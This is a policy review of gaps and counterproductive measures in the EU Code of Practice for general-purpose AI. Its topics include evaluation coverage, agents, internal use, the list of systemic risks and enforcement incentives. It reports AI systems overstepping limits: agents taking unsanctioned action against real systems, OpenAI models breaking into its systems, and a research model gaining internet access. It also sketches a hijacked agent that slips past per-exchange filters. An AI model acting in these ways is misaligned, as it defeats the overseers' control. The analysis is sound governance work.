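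On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for hallucination, a model's tendency to present false information as fact, and 31.2% tested for unreliable performance. Five questions concerned autonomy, but no question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research, which are capabilities central to loss of control.

Prandi and colleagues then grouped the capabilities and propensities under the four mandatory risks. They had to devise the grouping themselves because the Code does not link the lists to the risks.

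| Risk | Labels counted | Compared with all questions | What the labels mostly reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88% | Hallucination and bias; 642 concern manipulation itself |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | Harmful use of abilities and lawlessness; 17 concern the weapons |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Lawlessness; 31 concern cyberattacks |
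| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 813 concern misalignment, mostly through exam questions on ethical theory |

One question can carry several labels, so the percentages overstate how many questions bear on each risk. Some labels also look too generous. Gemini labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a model's tendency to use its abilities harmfully, which is hard to believe of difficult academic questions. That label accounts for more than half of the weapons total.

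The zeros are probably accurate, because the tests consist of exam questions, which can hardly show whether a model would evade its supervisors. The agreement scores do little to confirm the zeros, since a sample of 597 questions is unlikely to have included many from the rarest categories. The scores mainly reflect how well Gemini handled the common ones.

The zeros apply only to these six benchmarks. Pistillo cites RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks. Developers also commission specialised evaluations, which they often keep confidential. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge those evaluations but argue that the public cannot use tests it never sees to hold companies to account.

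Filling this gap would take better tests rather than more text in the Code, which already lists all three untested capabilities. The researchers suggest that the AI Office issue calls for such tests. Until good tests exist, a signatory can truthfully say that it ran many recognised safety tests even if it learned almost nothing from them about loss of control.

### How newer systems behave

AI agents use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited human supervision. Anthropic tested this by having its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees wanted, but it lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and offering steep discounts when employees asked.

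*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) applies the Act and the Code to AI agents and finds the Code's rules for identifying and assessing risks fairly well suited to them. The Code requires open-ended evaluations that draw out what a model can do when connected to tools, and it lists collusion between AI systems as a source of risk. A provider might therefore have to give an agent a long task, such as managing customer requests, and watch whether it starts to pursue the goal in harmful ways.

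They find the Code's safeguards less suitable for agents. Filters and trained refusals work best when the harm lies in one request, such as a question about building a weapon, but an agent can cause harm through a long series of steps that each look innocent. For example, an attacker who hijacks a financial-advice agent could have it keep giving sensible answers while slowly steering the user towards bad decisions. A filter that checks one exchange at a time would probably miss this.

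The Code also gives little guidance on supervising agents. It lists loss of control as a risk and evading oversight as a dangerous capability, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that it does not cover emergency stops or protocols for human oversight. It includes safeguards for groups of interacting agents, such as identification and incident monitoring, only as optional examples.

The drafters had some reason not to list a way to stop an agent among the safeguards. The chapter covers models, not the complete systems that companies build from them, and Article 14 of the Act already requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or similar procedure. But many agents do not count as high-risk systems, and splitting the responsibility makes little sense when one company both develops the model and runs the agent. The listed safeguards are also only examples. Signatories must adopt whatever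 safeguards are "appropriate", so the AI Office could argue that an agent capable of serious harm needs a way to stop it. The Code therefore mainly lacks guidance on this point, which the Office can provide without changing the Code.

### Scoring a text against a rubric

A rubric is a fixed list of topics with a scale for each, so a reviewer checks every topic, not only the ones that come to mind. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) built one in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* to compare the policies of seven countries and the EU. They score all of a jurisdiction's official documents together, because a country's best-known law can leave out duties that appear elsewhere.

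The researchers' criteria cover whether the documents govern serious AI risks, whether the responsible institutions can carry them out, how much of an AI system's life they cover, and what protection they give the people affected. The researchers score public benefit and innovation separately. Each sub-criterion has "ordered anchors", which describe what a text must contain to earn each score, and the scorer must cite the provision that justifies the score. The scorer also records the search, the missing evidence and the cutoff date, so that someone else can check a claim that something is missing.

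For example, a hypothetical anchor scale for incident reporting might give a text 0 if it does not mention incidents, 1 if it recommends reporting them, 2 if it requires reports, and 3 if it also sets deadlines and names the recipient. The Code would score 3, because a signatory must report a serious incident to the AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The perfect score would hide the fact that no measure requires a signatory to report a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, unless it forms part of the pattern behind a serious incident. A rubric can find only the omissions its designers thought of. It also gives credit for including a provision, so a measure with a wide loophole can score as well as a sound one. Prabhakar and colleagues say their scores describe policy on paper and do not estimate enforcement or results.

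A checklist that only counts topics can rate a text as nearly complete even if it obliges nobody to do anything. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the EU. They recorded confirmed absences as well as rules. Sixteen jurisdictions had something on at least three of the four topics, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

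### Models used inside a company before release

Developers often use their strongest models in-house long before releasing them. Pistillo recounts that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before its release, and companies increasingly use unreleased models to help build the next ones. A dangerous model can therefore do harm, or help create a more dangerous one, before any rule tied to its release applies.

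The Code does cover this period. According to the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, signatories promise to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Before release, a signatory must:

- write a safety framework that takes into account the models it is developing or using, as well as those it sells;
- run simpler evaluations at "trigger points" of its own choosing, such as a certain amount of training or a wider group of users;
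- continue developing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable;
- protect the model against theft, unless the exemption for weaker models applies;
- report serious incidents, including within five days if a model copies its own weights out of the company's control.

The most demanding checks come later. Before putting the model on the market, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment, normally with external evaluators. It must also send the AI Office its Model Report by the time of release. If the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, as long as the signatory sends an interim version without delay.

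The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models, but the internal use has already happened by the time the company reports it. A model that the company never releases may never have its own report. The Office might find some information about it in reports on released models, which must outline how the company plans to use other AI models in further development.

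#### Whether the Act reaches internal use

Pistillo treats it as an open question whether the Act applies to models used only in-house. Article 2(1) supports a broad reading, because it covers companies that put AI systems into service, organisations in the EU that use them, and systems whose output people use in the EU. Article 2(6) and Article 2(8) support a narrower reading, because they exempt scientific research and any research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo argues that these provisions can be reconciled by reading them alongside the Act's definitions and recitals.

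Article 55 complicates the exemptions because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. A company could argue that this duty starts only when the model reaches the market. The AI Office could reply that a duty to assess risks from development makes little sense if it starts after most development has finished. The Commission's guidelines settle some cases by treating certain internal uses as placing a model on the market.

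California's Senate Bill 53 avoids much of this uncertainty by explicitly covering internal use. Pistillo notes that it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their most advanced models.

#### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It described the pause and the changes that followed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

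The pause resembles what Measure 4.2 of the Code requires when a signatory finds a model's risks unacceptable. But each company sets its own criteria, so another signatory with defensible criteria could have judged the same event acceptable and kept training without breaching the measure.

OpenAI probably did not have to report the event to the AI Office either. The Code's reporting deadlines apply to serious harm, such as a death, a serious cybersecurity breach or major disruption of critical infrastructure. Limited internet access that led to none of these would be a near miss. A near miss can oblige a signatory to review its safety framework, or to update the report on a similar model already on the market, but it does not require an incident report. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the Office might not have learned of the episode through the Code for months, if at all.

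Other rules share this weakness. Schwab and colleagues describe a 2026 comparison by Gomez and colleagues, who found that neither the EU Act nor the Californian law required reports of near misses or provided a way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. Schwab and colleagues found the same omissions across their own sample.

OpenAI's new safeguards also go further than the Code's specific requirements. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The Code lets a company choose wider staff access as a trigger point but does not require this, and the check can be light. A reviewer who repeated the comparison with company practice today would therefore find two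 candidate gaps in the Code: no mandatory review before staff use, and no requirement for a tested way to stop a model.

### The dispute over the list of systemic risks

The longest-running argument about gaps is over which risks every signatory must assess. The first draft, published in late 2024, listed six categories: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Hugging Face argued in *EU AI Act* (2024) that the list favoured remote dangers over likely ones. Hugging Face has an interest in the outcome, since many small developers share their models on its platform.

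Its main complaint was that the list left out unintended harm. Companies are rapidly putting AI into critical services, and a fault in AI-written code could cause a worldwide outage like the one that followed a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024. A model that summarises people's legal and personal histories for a benefits office could cause many of them to be wrongly denied support. The Act itself mentions major accidents and disruption of critical sectors as examples of systemic risk.

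Hugging Face also objected to where the categories came from. Several large developers had already written safety policies about the same risks, so they could easily accept the list, but outsiders had played little part in defining or measuring those risks. A gap in the companies' policies could therefore become a gap in the Code.

By the third draft, the mandatory list had shrunk to the four risks in the final text and no longer included discrimination. In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face accepted cyber offence as concrete and measurable but rejected the other three. It cited a study that found no immediate biological risk from current language models, complained that developers could decide for themselves what counts as harmful manipulation, and called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than a plausible hazard. It argued that small and open developers could not show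 they had done enough without scientific agreement on how to test for these risks. It proposed moving the three to the list of additional risks until the next review of the Code.

In their closing statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs started from the Act's definition and wrote that a systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On that reading, help with designing a weapon belongs on the list because it becomes more dangerous as models improve. A biased hiring tool may not belong, because a much weaker model could cause the same harm. The chapter also adopts the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet assess fully, so a risk can't be excluded just because the evidence is unsettled.

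The drafters responded to the complaint about small developers by saying that they expected these duties to apply to only a handful of companies, and that newcomers should have a lighter process. Hugging Face replied that small teams were increasingly building models that matched the best ones.

Later events have weakened part of the company's case. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models broke into its systems. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, in ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Loss of control is no longer purely hypothetical, though these incidents were far smaller than the disasters that most worry people who theorise about it. Schwab and colleagues also report that newer models can give meaningful help towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

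The company's complaint about definitions has held up better. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, says that policymakers still have no shared, usable understanding of "loss of control", although the term appears in the Code and in companies' own policies. Two signatories could therefore assess the risk conscientiously but measure different things.

The final Code partly addresses the complaint about accidents. Besides assessing the four mandatory risks, a signatory must list other possible systemic risks. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, gives major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples.

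These risks receive weaker treatment, however. The signatory decides whether each one meets the Act's definition, and it may use other criteria if capability tiers don't suit a risk. Whether the outage example counts depends on how the phrase "specific to" the most advanced capabilities is read. A company could argue that weaker models also write faulty code, so the risk is not specific to its own model. Hugging Face would answer that businesses entrust critical code to a model only because it is so capable. Gardhouse and colleagues see the same uncertainty in cases of discrimination and criticise the Act for building the most advanced capabilities into its definition of systemic risk. If they are right, redrafting the Code could help only a little.

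### Telling a gap from a deliberate omission

Drafters will reject a finding if they have already considered the point and can say why they left it out. Before calling an omission a gap, a reviewer should therefore look for signs that it was deliberate, ideally starting with earlier drafts. The first draft made automated AI research a category of its own, and Hugging Face argued that it was at most a factor that made other risks worse. The final Code treats it much as Hugging Face suggested, as a source of risk. The drafts don't prove that the comment caused the change, but they show that the drafters had not forgotten the subject. A reviewer who wants a separate category for it has to argue that the drafters made the wrong choice.

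The drafters mentioned near misses in several measures elsewhere in the code, so they probably had them in mind when they wrote the reporting rules. They likely left them out because Article 55 requires providers to report only serious incidents. A proposal for mandatory near-miss reports should therefore go to legislators, but the AI Office could invite voluntary reports in the meantime.

Internal use is harder to classify. The drafters clearly meant to cover development, but they do not explain in the chapter why the full assessment can wait until release. They may have wanted to avoid repeatedly assessing unfinished models, or doubted that the Act allowed more. If Article 55 applies to models before release, the late assessment is a gap in the code that new wording could close. If Article 2(8) prevents that, the gap is in the Act. The reviewer should record both possibilities and the legal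 question that decides between them, rather than guess.

A stated reason can also go out of date. The chapter's recitals describe safety methods as still evolving, which was a fair reason in 2025 not to prescribe a particular way of stopping an agent. That reason is weaker now that at least one large signatory has a system that can halt its models' output in seconds. The reviewer only needs to show that the method now exists and that other companies could reasonably adopt it, not that the drafters made a mistake.

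## Measures that backfire

Drafters usually close a gap by adding a measure, which can itself do harm when companies follow it or officials enforce it. For AI rules, most evidence of such harm is prediction, because drafters and legislators changed many of the criticised provisions before anyone had to follow them. Older laws on steamboats, road vehicles and computer hacking stayed in force long enough for their results to be known.

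### Fixed numbers that lock in today's methods

The Code's second draft, from December 2024, attached "key performance indicators" to its measures. One indicator concerned elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do, for example with better prompts or extra tools, so that testers don't miss a dangerous ability. For evaluations supporting a company's highest risk tiers, the draft called for engineering hours on elicitation equal to 75% of the hours spent on the company's largest non-safety project.

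An hours target is meant to make testing thorough, but it measures effort, so a company that becomes more efficient can fall below it. Suppose a company spends 100,000 engineering hours on its largest commercial project and must therefore spend 75,000 hours on elicitation. Its engineers then write software that finds more of the model's dangerous abilities in 15,000 hours. The company now misses the target by 60,000 hours unless it adds work it doesn't need or stops using the software, which gives it a reason not to improve its tests.

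Microsoft made this objection in the two-page paper *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, which warned against "locking in current approaches" to risk assessment when companies should be developing new techniques and automated tools. The paper does not name its author, but an entry in Germany's public lobbying register, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), records that Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, the company's German subsidiary, sent it to the federal economics ministry on 10 February 2025.

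Microsoft had an interest in a looser text, and in the same paper it opposed "non-restrictive" access for external evaluators and detailed rules on protecting model weights. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reports that the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl later accused large technology companies of lobbying the Commission to weaken the Code. Microsoft's interest does not make the lock-in argument wrong, and a critic with no product to defend attacked the same indicator.

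*Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and by then an independent researcher, judged most of the draft feasible for big companies. His main exception was the indicator that set safety staffing at 75% of a company's largest project. That project may be the company's next leading model, with dozens or even hundreds of people working on it, so meeting the target would require the company to nearly double its engineering staff or cut its other work sharply. Brundage also thought it harmful to separate safety projects from the rest, since engineers should combine the two. A company could also meet the target without any extra testing, by splitting its largest project in two or relabelling ordinary engineering as safety work.

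Another indicator set the number of organisations with which a company should share its best practices for collecting evidence. Brundage pointed out that open publication would help small companies more, because they lack the contacts to be chosen as recipients. A company could have met the target by sharing its methods with a few partners, without publishing them.

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: when a measurement becomes a target, people work towards the measurement and neglect what it stood for. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, apply it to outside audits of AI companies. They add that standards bodies traditionally take years to revise standards, while AI capabilities can change within months. They recommend keeping an audit's goals fixed and letting its methods change, but warn that very flexible standards encourage companies to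 shop for a lenient auditor.

#### Two older laws with fixed and flexible terms

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 set fixed numbers that stayed in force after the reason for them no longer held. Parliament had in mind steam traction engines, some weighing 12 to 14 tons, that frightened horses and blocked narrow lanes. The Act limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles per hour in the country and two in towns, and required a person with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead. By the 1880s and 1890s inventors were building far lighter cars, but the same rules applied to them. In 1896 Parliament finally abolished the flag and raised the limit to 14 miles per hour.

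The rules clearly outlasted the machines they were written for. Some commentators have argued that the rules also made Britain lose its early lead in car-making, but this is much harder to establish because Britain differed from France, Germany and the United States in many other ways. The alleged harm is also economic. One member of Parliament predicted in 1865 that slower engines would obstruct traffic more, but it is unclear whether the speed limits made the roads more dangerous.

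Early American steamboat law had the opposite problem of being too vague. An 1838 act required steamboats to carry "suitable" lifeboats and left each inspector to decide what that meant. In July 1852 at least 70 people died in the wreck of the Henry Clay, which was racing a rival on the Hudson River with about 500 passengers and only two lifeboats. Congress passed a new law 33 days later that specified the number of lifeboats, the materials for boilers and a pressure test. Accidents continued, but steamboats became safer.

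Fixed numbers can therefore work well when they specify the protection itself, such as the number of lifeboats, but the elicitation indicator specified only the labour that went into the protection. Microsoft's alternative, "outcome-oriented" measures that let providers choose their own methods, carries the same risk as the word "suitable", and the final Code already has a loophole because it lets providers set their own thresholds. The drafters dropped the performance indicators from the third draft, so nobody found out whether the hours target would have discouraged better tools.

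#### Work that takes attention away from safety

A measure can draw effort away from safety even if it sets no numerical target. Microsoft predicted that reports every six months on whether a company's safety framework was adequate, and whether the company followed it, would divert safety engineers into redundant paperwork. That is hard to believe of a large company, given Brundage's estimate that one already managing its major risks would need at most one more programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer, not counting the 75% target.

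He did share a milder form of the worry, that pointless paperwork would make a company's staff think badly of safety. He suggested letting companies reuse the reports they already publish, or letting outside assessors work inside a company for a week every few months and write its compliance reports themselves.

A long list of risks can also backfire. Ball and Brundage (2024), in *On the EU AI Code of Practice*, warned that the first draft's list of systemic risks would spread the attention of companies and regulators too thin. They wanted to include only risks that a developer can measure before release, and to add new ones only if they were extreme, on the scale of $10 billion in damage. Hugging Face wanted the list to cover accidents and other unintended harm, which would have caused some of the dilution that Ball and Brundage feared. Neither side offered evidence of how much attention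 each extra risk takes.

### Lighter rules for small and open-source developers

Another indicator in the second draft set the share of research hours that a provider's own staff should spend on exploratory safety research. The share was 10% for most providers, but 0% for small and medium-sized companies and for providers that release only open-source models.

Brundage objected that the draft asked less of the releases that are hardest to undo. As he read it, a company could publish the weights of a model posing a systemic risk without any staff red teaming, while a company offering the same model through an API, an online connection to a model on its own servers, had to do some. He called this "exactly backwards". A company that offers a model through an API can watch for misuse, block users, add filters or withdraw the model. A company that publishes the weights can do none of this for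 copies people have already downloaded, and users can often remove the safeguards, so its last chance to find a dangerous ability is before release.

There are good reasons to impose lighter duties on small developers. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and documentation over far more revenue, so identical duties can protect it from competition. Some historians say this happened after the US Meat Inspection Act of 1906. The largest meatpackers came to support federal inspection once taxpayers were to pay for it, while compliance costs were a heavier burden for smaller rivals. Larger companies also tend to build the more dangerous models, and open release lets independent researchers examine a model directly. Brundage accepted that it was good to avoid crushing open source, but objected to treating a loose link between size and risk as a fixed rule.

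These reasons justify lighter paperwork better than they justify less testing. A requirement set as a percentage of research hours already scales with company size, so 10% in a team of ten is one person's work. The team would still struggle to write long reports, which is why Brundage thought outside assessors could be especially useful to small companies.

Brundage blamed the legislators, who had asked for rules proportionate to risk while treating small companies and open source as nearly untouchable. He doubted that the AI Office could resolve the conflict. However, the drafters seem to have had some room on open-source models, because the Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

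#### Credit for someone else's precautions

Ball and Brundage found a related problem in the first draft, which asked for less comprehensive measures if a new model would probably have the same capabilities as models that other companies had already deployed safely. Suppose the first company to release a model with a certain biological ability adds filters and monitors its users, and no harm follows. A second company could cite that record to release an equally capable model with fewer precautions, even though the filters and monitoring may be why the first model caused no harm.

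The final Code's exception for "similarly safe" models is a narrower form of this idea, though a model should not qualify if it lacks a safeguard that the comparison model has.

Brundage also criticised a passage that let signatories not tell the AI Office about a powerful model if they had strong reason to believe they would not sell it in the EU. Such a model could still harm Europeans through an accident, theft or use elsewhere. He expected unreported models to account for a growing share of the risk, but thought the problem came from the Act, whose rules depend on a model being placed on the EU market.

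All of these are predictions. Ball and Brundage reasoned from the wording of drafts and did not cite a case where a lighter duty led to a harmful release.

### Duties to disclose what a company finds

A company can disclose only the problems it knows about, and it learns about them by looking. A duty to disclose therefore gives it a reason to avoid testing, because it may have to hand the results to a regulator, its customers or a court.

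An invented example shows how this can change a decision. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious flaw. A test costs €0.2 million, always finds the flaw, and lets the company repair it. Without the test, a flaw has a 10% chance of coming to light later and costing the company €50 million. The test avoids an expected loss of €1 million (20% × 10% × €50 million).

| Situation | Expected loss the test avoids | Expected cost of testing and disclosing | Cheaper choice |
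|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to disclose | €1.0 million | €0.2 million | Test |
| Public disclosure, costing €4.5 million per flaw in lost sales and legal fees | €1.0 million | €1.1 million | Don't test |
| Confidential disclosure to a regulator, costing €1 million per flaw | €1.0 million | €0.4 million | Test |
| Public disclosure, and outside researchers raise the chance of exposure to 40% | €4.0 million | €1.1 million | Test |

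A company that decides not to test breaks no disclosure rule, because it has no results to hide, but it releases any flaw the test would have found to the public. A regulator could make disclosure less risky for companies by keeping it confidential, make ignorance riskier by helping outsiders look for flaws, or make the test compulsory.

The Code uses two of these remedies by requiring signatories to evaluate their models and to send their full reports to the AI Office rather than publish them. Signatories still have some freedom over how thoroughly they evaluate.

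The second draft would have made the incentive worse. One of its indicators was that assessments of a company's safety framework "yield a positive result". Brundage expected honest assessments to give mixed results and feared that companies would bias the process towards a fully positive result, perhaps through small choices not meant to be dishonest. He suggested asking for a "generally positive" result, or writing a rubric to make the judgement more objective.

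Companies sometimes disclose problems voluntarily. OpenAI published an account of its September 2026 pause even though the Code probably did not require it to report the event. But we can infer little from one company's disclosure about what others have kept quiet or avoided finding out.

#### Disclosure that helps an attacker

Disclosure can also help attackers. The second draft required companies to give the AI Office forecasts of what their future models could do. Brundage warned that attackers could use a poorly protected collection of forecasts to learn which company to hack and what to look for. Until the EU showed that it could guard such material, for instance in a secure room with vetted staff, he wanted it to ask about capabilities, goals, risks and safeguards, but not about forecasts or secret methods. He said this was one of the recommendations he was least sure of.

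The final Code keeps a version of the duty by requiring signatories to estimate when their models will exceed their current risk tier. The Office needs these estimates to prepare for more dangerous models, so it makes more sense to protect them better than to stop collecting them.

#### Safe harbours for people who look

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal action or other penalties if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues propose one for independent auditors and researchers who test AI systems in good faith. It is a remedy for two fears:

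- An auditor, usually much smaller than the developer, may face liability out of proportion to its fee. It might fear a lawsuit, for example, if its honest findings lower the developer's share price. Auditors may therefore turn down the most dangerous systems, which most need an independent check.
- A researcher who probes a model for weaknesses may break terms of service meant to stop misuse, and may lose the account or face legal threats.

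The proposal would protect testers from both lawsuits and account suspensions. In return, they would have to work under disclosed rules, report flaws responsibly, take no sensitive information for other uses and break no other laws. In a dispute, a court or other body could decide afterwards whether they had met the conditions. Companies can act before any legislation by publishing permission to test, setting up a channel for reports and promising not to retaliate. Many software companies already have similar policies for people who report security flaws.

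A safe harbour of this kind does not protect a developer that discloses its own flaws, so the developer faces the same consequences for disclosure as before. Instead, it raises the chance that someone else will find the flaw, as in the last row of the table. Protecting developers directly is riskier. Some have proposed limiting the liability of developers that submit to audits, but Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit would make things worse. They think a shield is most justified when users deliberately misuse a model in a way that the developer could not plausibly have prevented, even with best practices. Their own safe harbour must also avoid leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable.

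Brundage and colleagues argue from incentives and from experience in computer security, but do not measure how many tests fear of reprisal has prevented. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit from the protection.

Firmer historical evidence shows that a well-meant rule can reduce the supply of qualified inspectors. The 1838 steamboat act barred anyone with a financial interest in building steamboats from inspecting them. People who understood steamboats tended to invest in them, so judges had few qualified candidates and appointed some inspectors with doubtful credentials. A very strict reading of the Code's independence rule for external evaluators could similarly reduce the supply of qualified evaluators.

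### Broad wording in the hands of an enforcer

The people who enforce a rule can also use it for purposes its drafters did not intend. In *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, Chilson (2024) asked what an ambitious or hostile official could do with Senate Bill 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, as it neared its final votes. Neil Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist who had held a senior position at the US Federal Trade Commission, had opposed the bill from the start and called the AI-safety motives behind it "deeply misguided".

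SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Developers had to write a safety and security protocol, take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and submit statements that they had complied. Critical harm included at least $500 million in damage, but also other grave harms of "comparable severity".

#### Why enforcers might stretch a law

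Chilson used public choice theory, which assumes that officials respond to personal incentives as other people do. Legislators want credit for acting on a problem, and most of their work ends when a bill passes. Enforcers want successful cases, preferably against famous companies. They can win in court, bring a case that ends long after they have moved to another job, or persuade the company to settle. A company may settle even when it believes the law is on its side, because litigation is expensive.

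The FTC polices "unfair or deceptive" business practices and settles the overwhelming majority of these cases. The company usually accepts a consent order, a list of conditions on its conduct that typically lasts 20 years. Chilson thought SB 1047 resembled a consent order for a whole industry, with similar duties to keep records, undergo audits and report incidents. But SB 1047 would have imposed these duties on every covered developer in advance, whereas the FTC imposes an order on one company after accusing it of breaking the law. A state agency could also have changed the guidance on how to comply with SB 1047.

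#### The ambitious prosecutor

In Chilson's first scenario, set in 2030, a security company sends out a faulty update that stops millions of California computers from starting, including those of airlines and a power company. The damage comes to $400 million, and one person suffers severe kidney damage when a home dialysis machine fails. The security company had checked the update with a small subcontractor's tool that relied partly on a large AI developer's model.

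The prosecutor wants a prominent case. The security company did not develop the model, and the subcontractor has little money, so the prosecutor chooses the developer. The case then proceeds in four steps:

1. The prosecutor searches everything the developer has filed under the bill and demands more documents, which is costly for the developer even if no charge follows.
2. The damage is below $500 million, so the prosecutor argues that $400 million is of "comparable severity". The harm to critical infrastructure supports the argument.
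3. The bill excluded some harms to which a model had not materially contributed. The prosecutor replies that the model did contribute, because it failed to catch the error.
4. The prosecutor presents the accident itself as the best evidence that the developer did not take reasonable care.

Supporters answered such worries by saying that SB 1047 did not create strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. Chilson agreed that this was legally correct and that the latest text, unlike earlier versions, left a developer room to argue that it was not responsible for every bad outcome. But he replied that, after a disaster, the same supporters would cite the accident as proof that the developer should face enforcement.

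The second step is the weakest in court. A judge could reasonably say that the $500 million threshold means little if $400 million is enough. But a developer that fears years of litigation may settle before any judge rules, so even a weak reading can lead to a settlement. Chilson goes further and concludes that developers should expect enforcers to pursue them "no matter the underlying facts". But by his own account prosecutors prefer cases they can win, and a developer with good records would be a less attractive target.

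Chilson's real-life example is Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the FTC. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data from about 50 million Facebook profiles, in breach of Facebook's terms. Chilson found no evidence that this injured any user, and thought the FTC would probably not have brought a case without the public outcry. Because Facebook was already under a consent order, the FTC could allege many procedural failures. Chilson's reading of the case is open to dispute, since many people regard the misuse of personal data as a harm in itself.

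#### The hostile official

In the other scenario no accident happens. The people running California's Government Operations Agency simply want to slow or stop the development of new models. An earlier version of the bill required developers to certify to a regulator, before training, that a model was safe. A hostile regulator could have claimed that training must wait until it accepted the certificate. The later text only required developers to "transmit" a copy of their safety protocol, which weakened that claim. Chilson thought officials would still have several options:

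- They could investigate whether a protocol was adequate, and possibly obtain a court order to stop development in the meantime.
- They could issue guidance saying that reasonable care rules out releasing open-source models.
- They could cultivate whistleblowers inside the companies.
- They could change the threshold that decides which models the law covers.
- They could put deleted provisions back through the rules on audits or the guidance on unreasonable risk.

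Chilson admitted that these moves might seem improbable but regarded unlikely cases as a normal part of red teaming. He also thought an aggressive agency could probably persuade the few companies involved to cooperate with demands it had no power to enforce.

#### What the legislature deleted, and the veto

The legislature had already removed several provisions that could have been abused. It had dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division, although many of the division's powers passed to a new board. It had also dropped criminal penalties, fees on developers, the division's authority to create its own pre-release requirements for models, and a rule extending the bill to cheaper models with "similar performance" to the covered ones. Chilson noted that supporters had repeatedly dismissed the concerns behind many of these changes. The deletions show that legislators found some of the criticism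 worth acting on, but not that any official would have abused the powers.

Removing the similar-performance rule reduced the risk that a regulator would reach much smaller developers, but it also opened a gap for models that matched the largest ones with less computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones it covered. Nathan Calvin, an adviser on the bill, had argued that small specialised models are essentially beyond the reach of any regulation. His argument does not apply to general models trained with little computing, such as R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Training R1 took an estimated 3% of the bill's computing threshold, and the model outscored leading models from a few months earlier on one benchmark.

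Because of the veto, nobody ever enforced SB 1047, and Chilson's scenarios remain untested.

#### A law that enforcers did stretch

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) describes how the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 grew far beyond its purpose. Congress aimed it at skilled criminals who broke into sensitive systems, but in 1996 extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet and allowed private lawsuits. The law also penalised anyone who "exceeds authorized access", and prosecutors and employers argued that this included breaking a workplace computer policy. On that reading, an employee who checked personal email at work could be committing a federal offence.

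Federal courts disagreed about the phrase for years. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that it covers only people who obtain information they have no right to obtain. The case concerned a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for personal reasons. The correction came 35 years after the original act and 25 years after Congress broadened it. Dickinson opposes writing new laws for particular technologies and chose an example that suits this view, but the court record supports the main facts.

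Enforcers' incentives can also make them too lenient. Dickinson notes that officials who hope for a job in an industry have a reason to avoid offending its companies. He also suggests that self-interest may make drug regulators too cautious, because the public blames them for approving a harmful drug but rarely notices the patients who suffer while a good drug awaits approval. Public choice theory therefore gives a reviewer good reason to expect self-interested enforcement, but does not predict whether it will be too harsh or too lenient.

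A company can use a broad term in the Code, such as "appropriate", to defend lenient risk tiers, and a hostile official could use the same word to reject sensible ones. Europe has no equivalent of the ambitious local prosecutors Chilson describes, because only the Commission enforces the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, and companies can challenge its decisions in the EU courts. But a company that depends on the AI Office's goodwill has a reason to concede a doubtful point, much as FTC defendants do when they settle. Because the Safety and Security chapter covers so few companies, officials could settle many such points in private, without a court ruling on them.

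## How a structured review is designed and run

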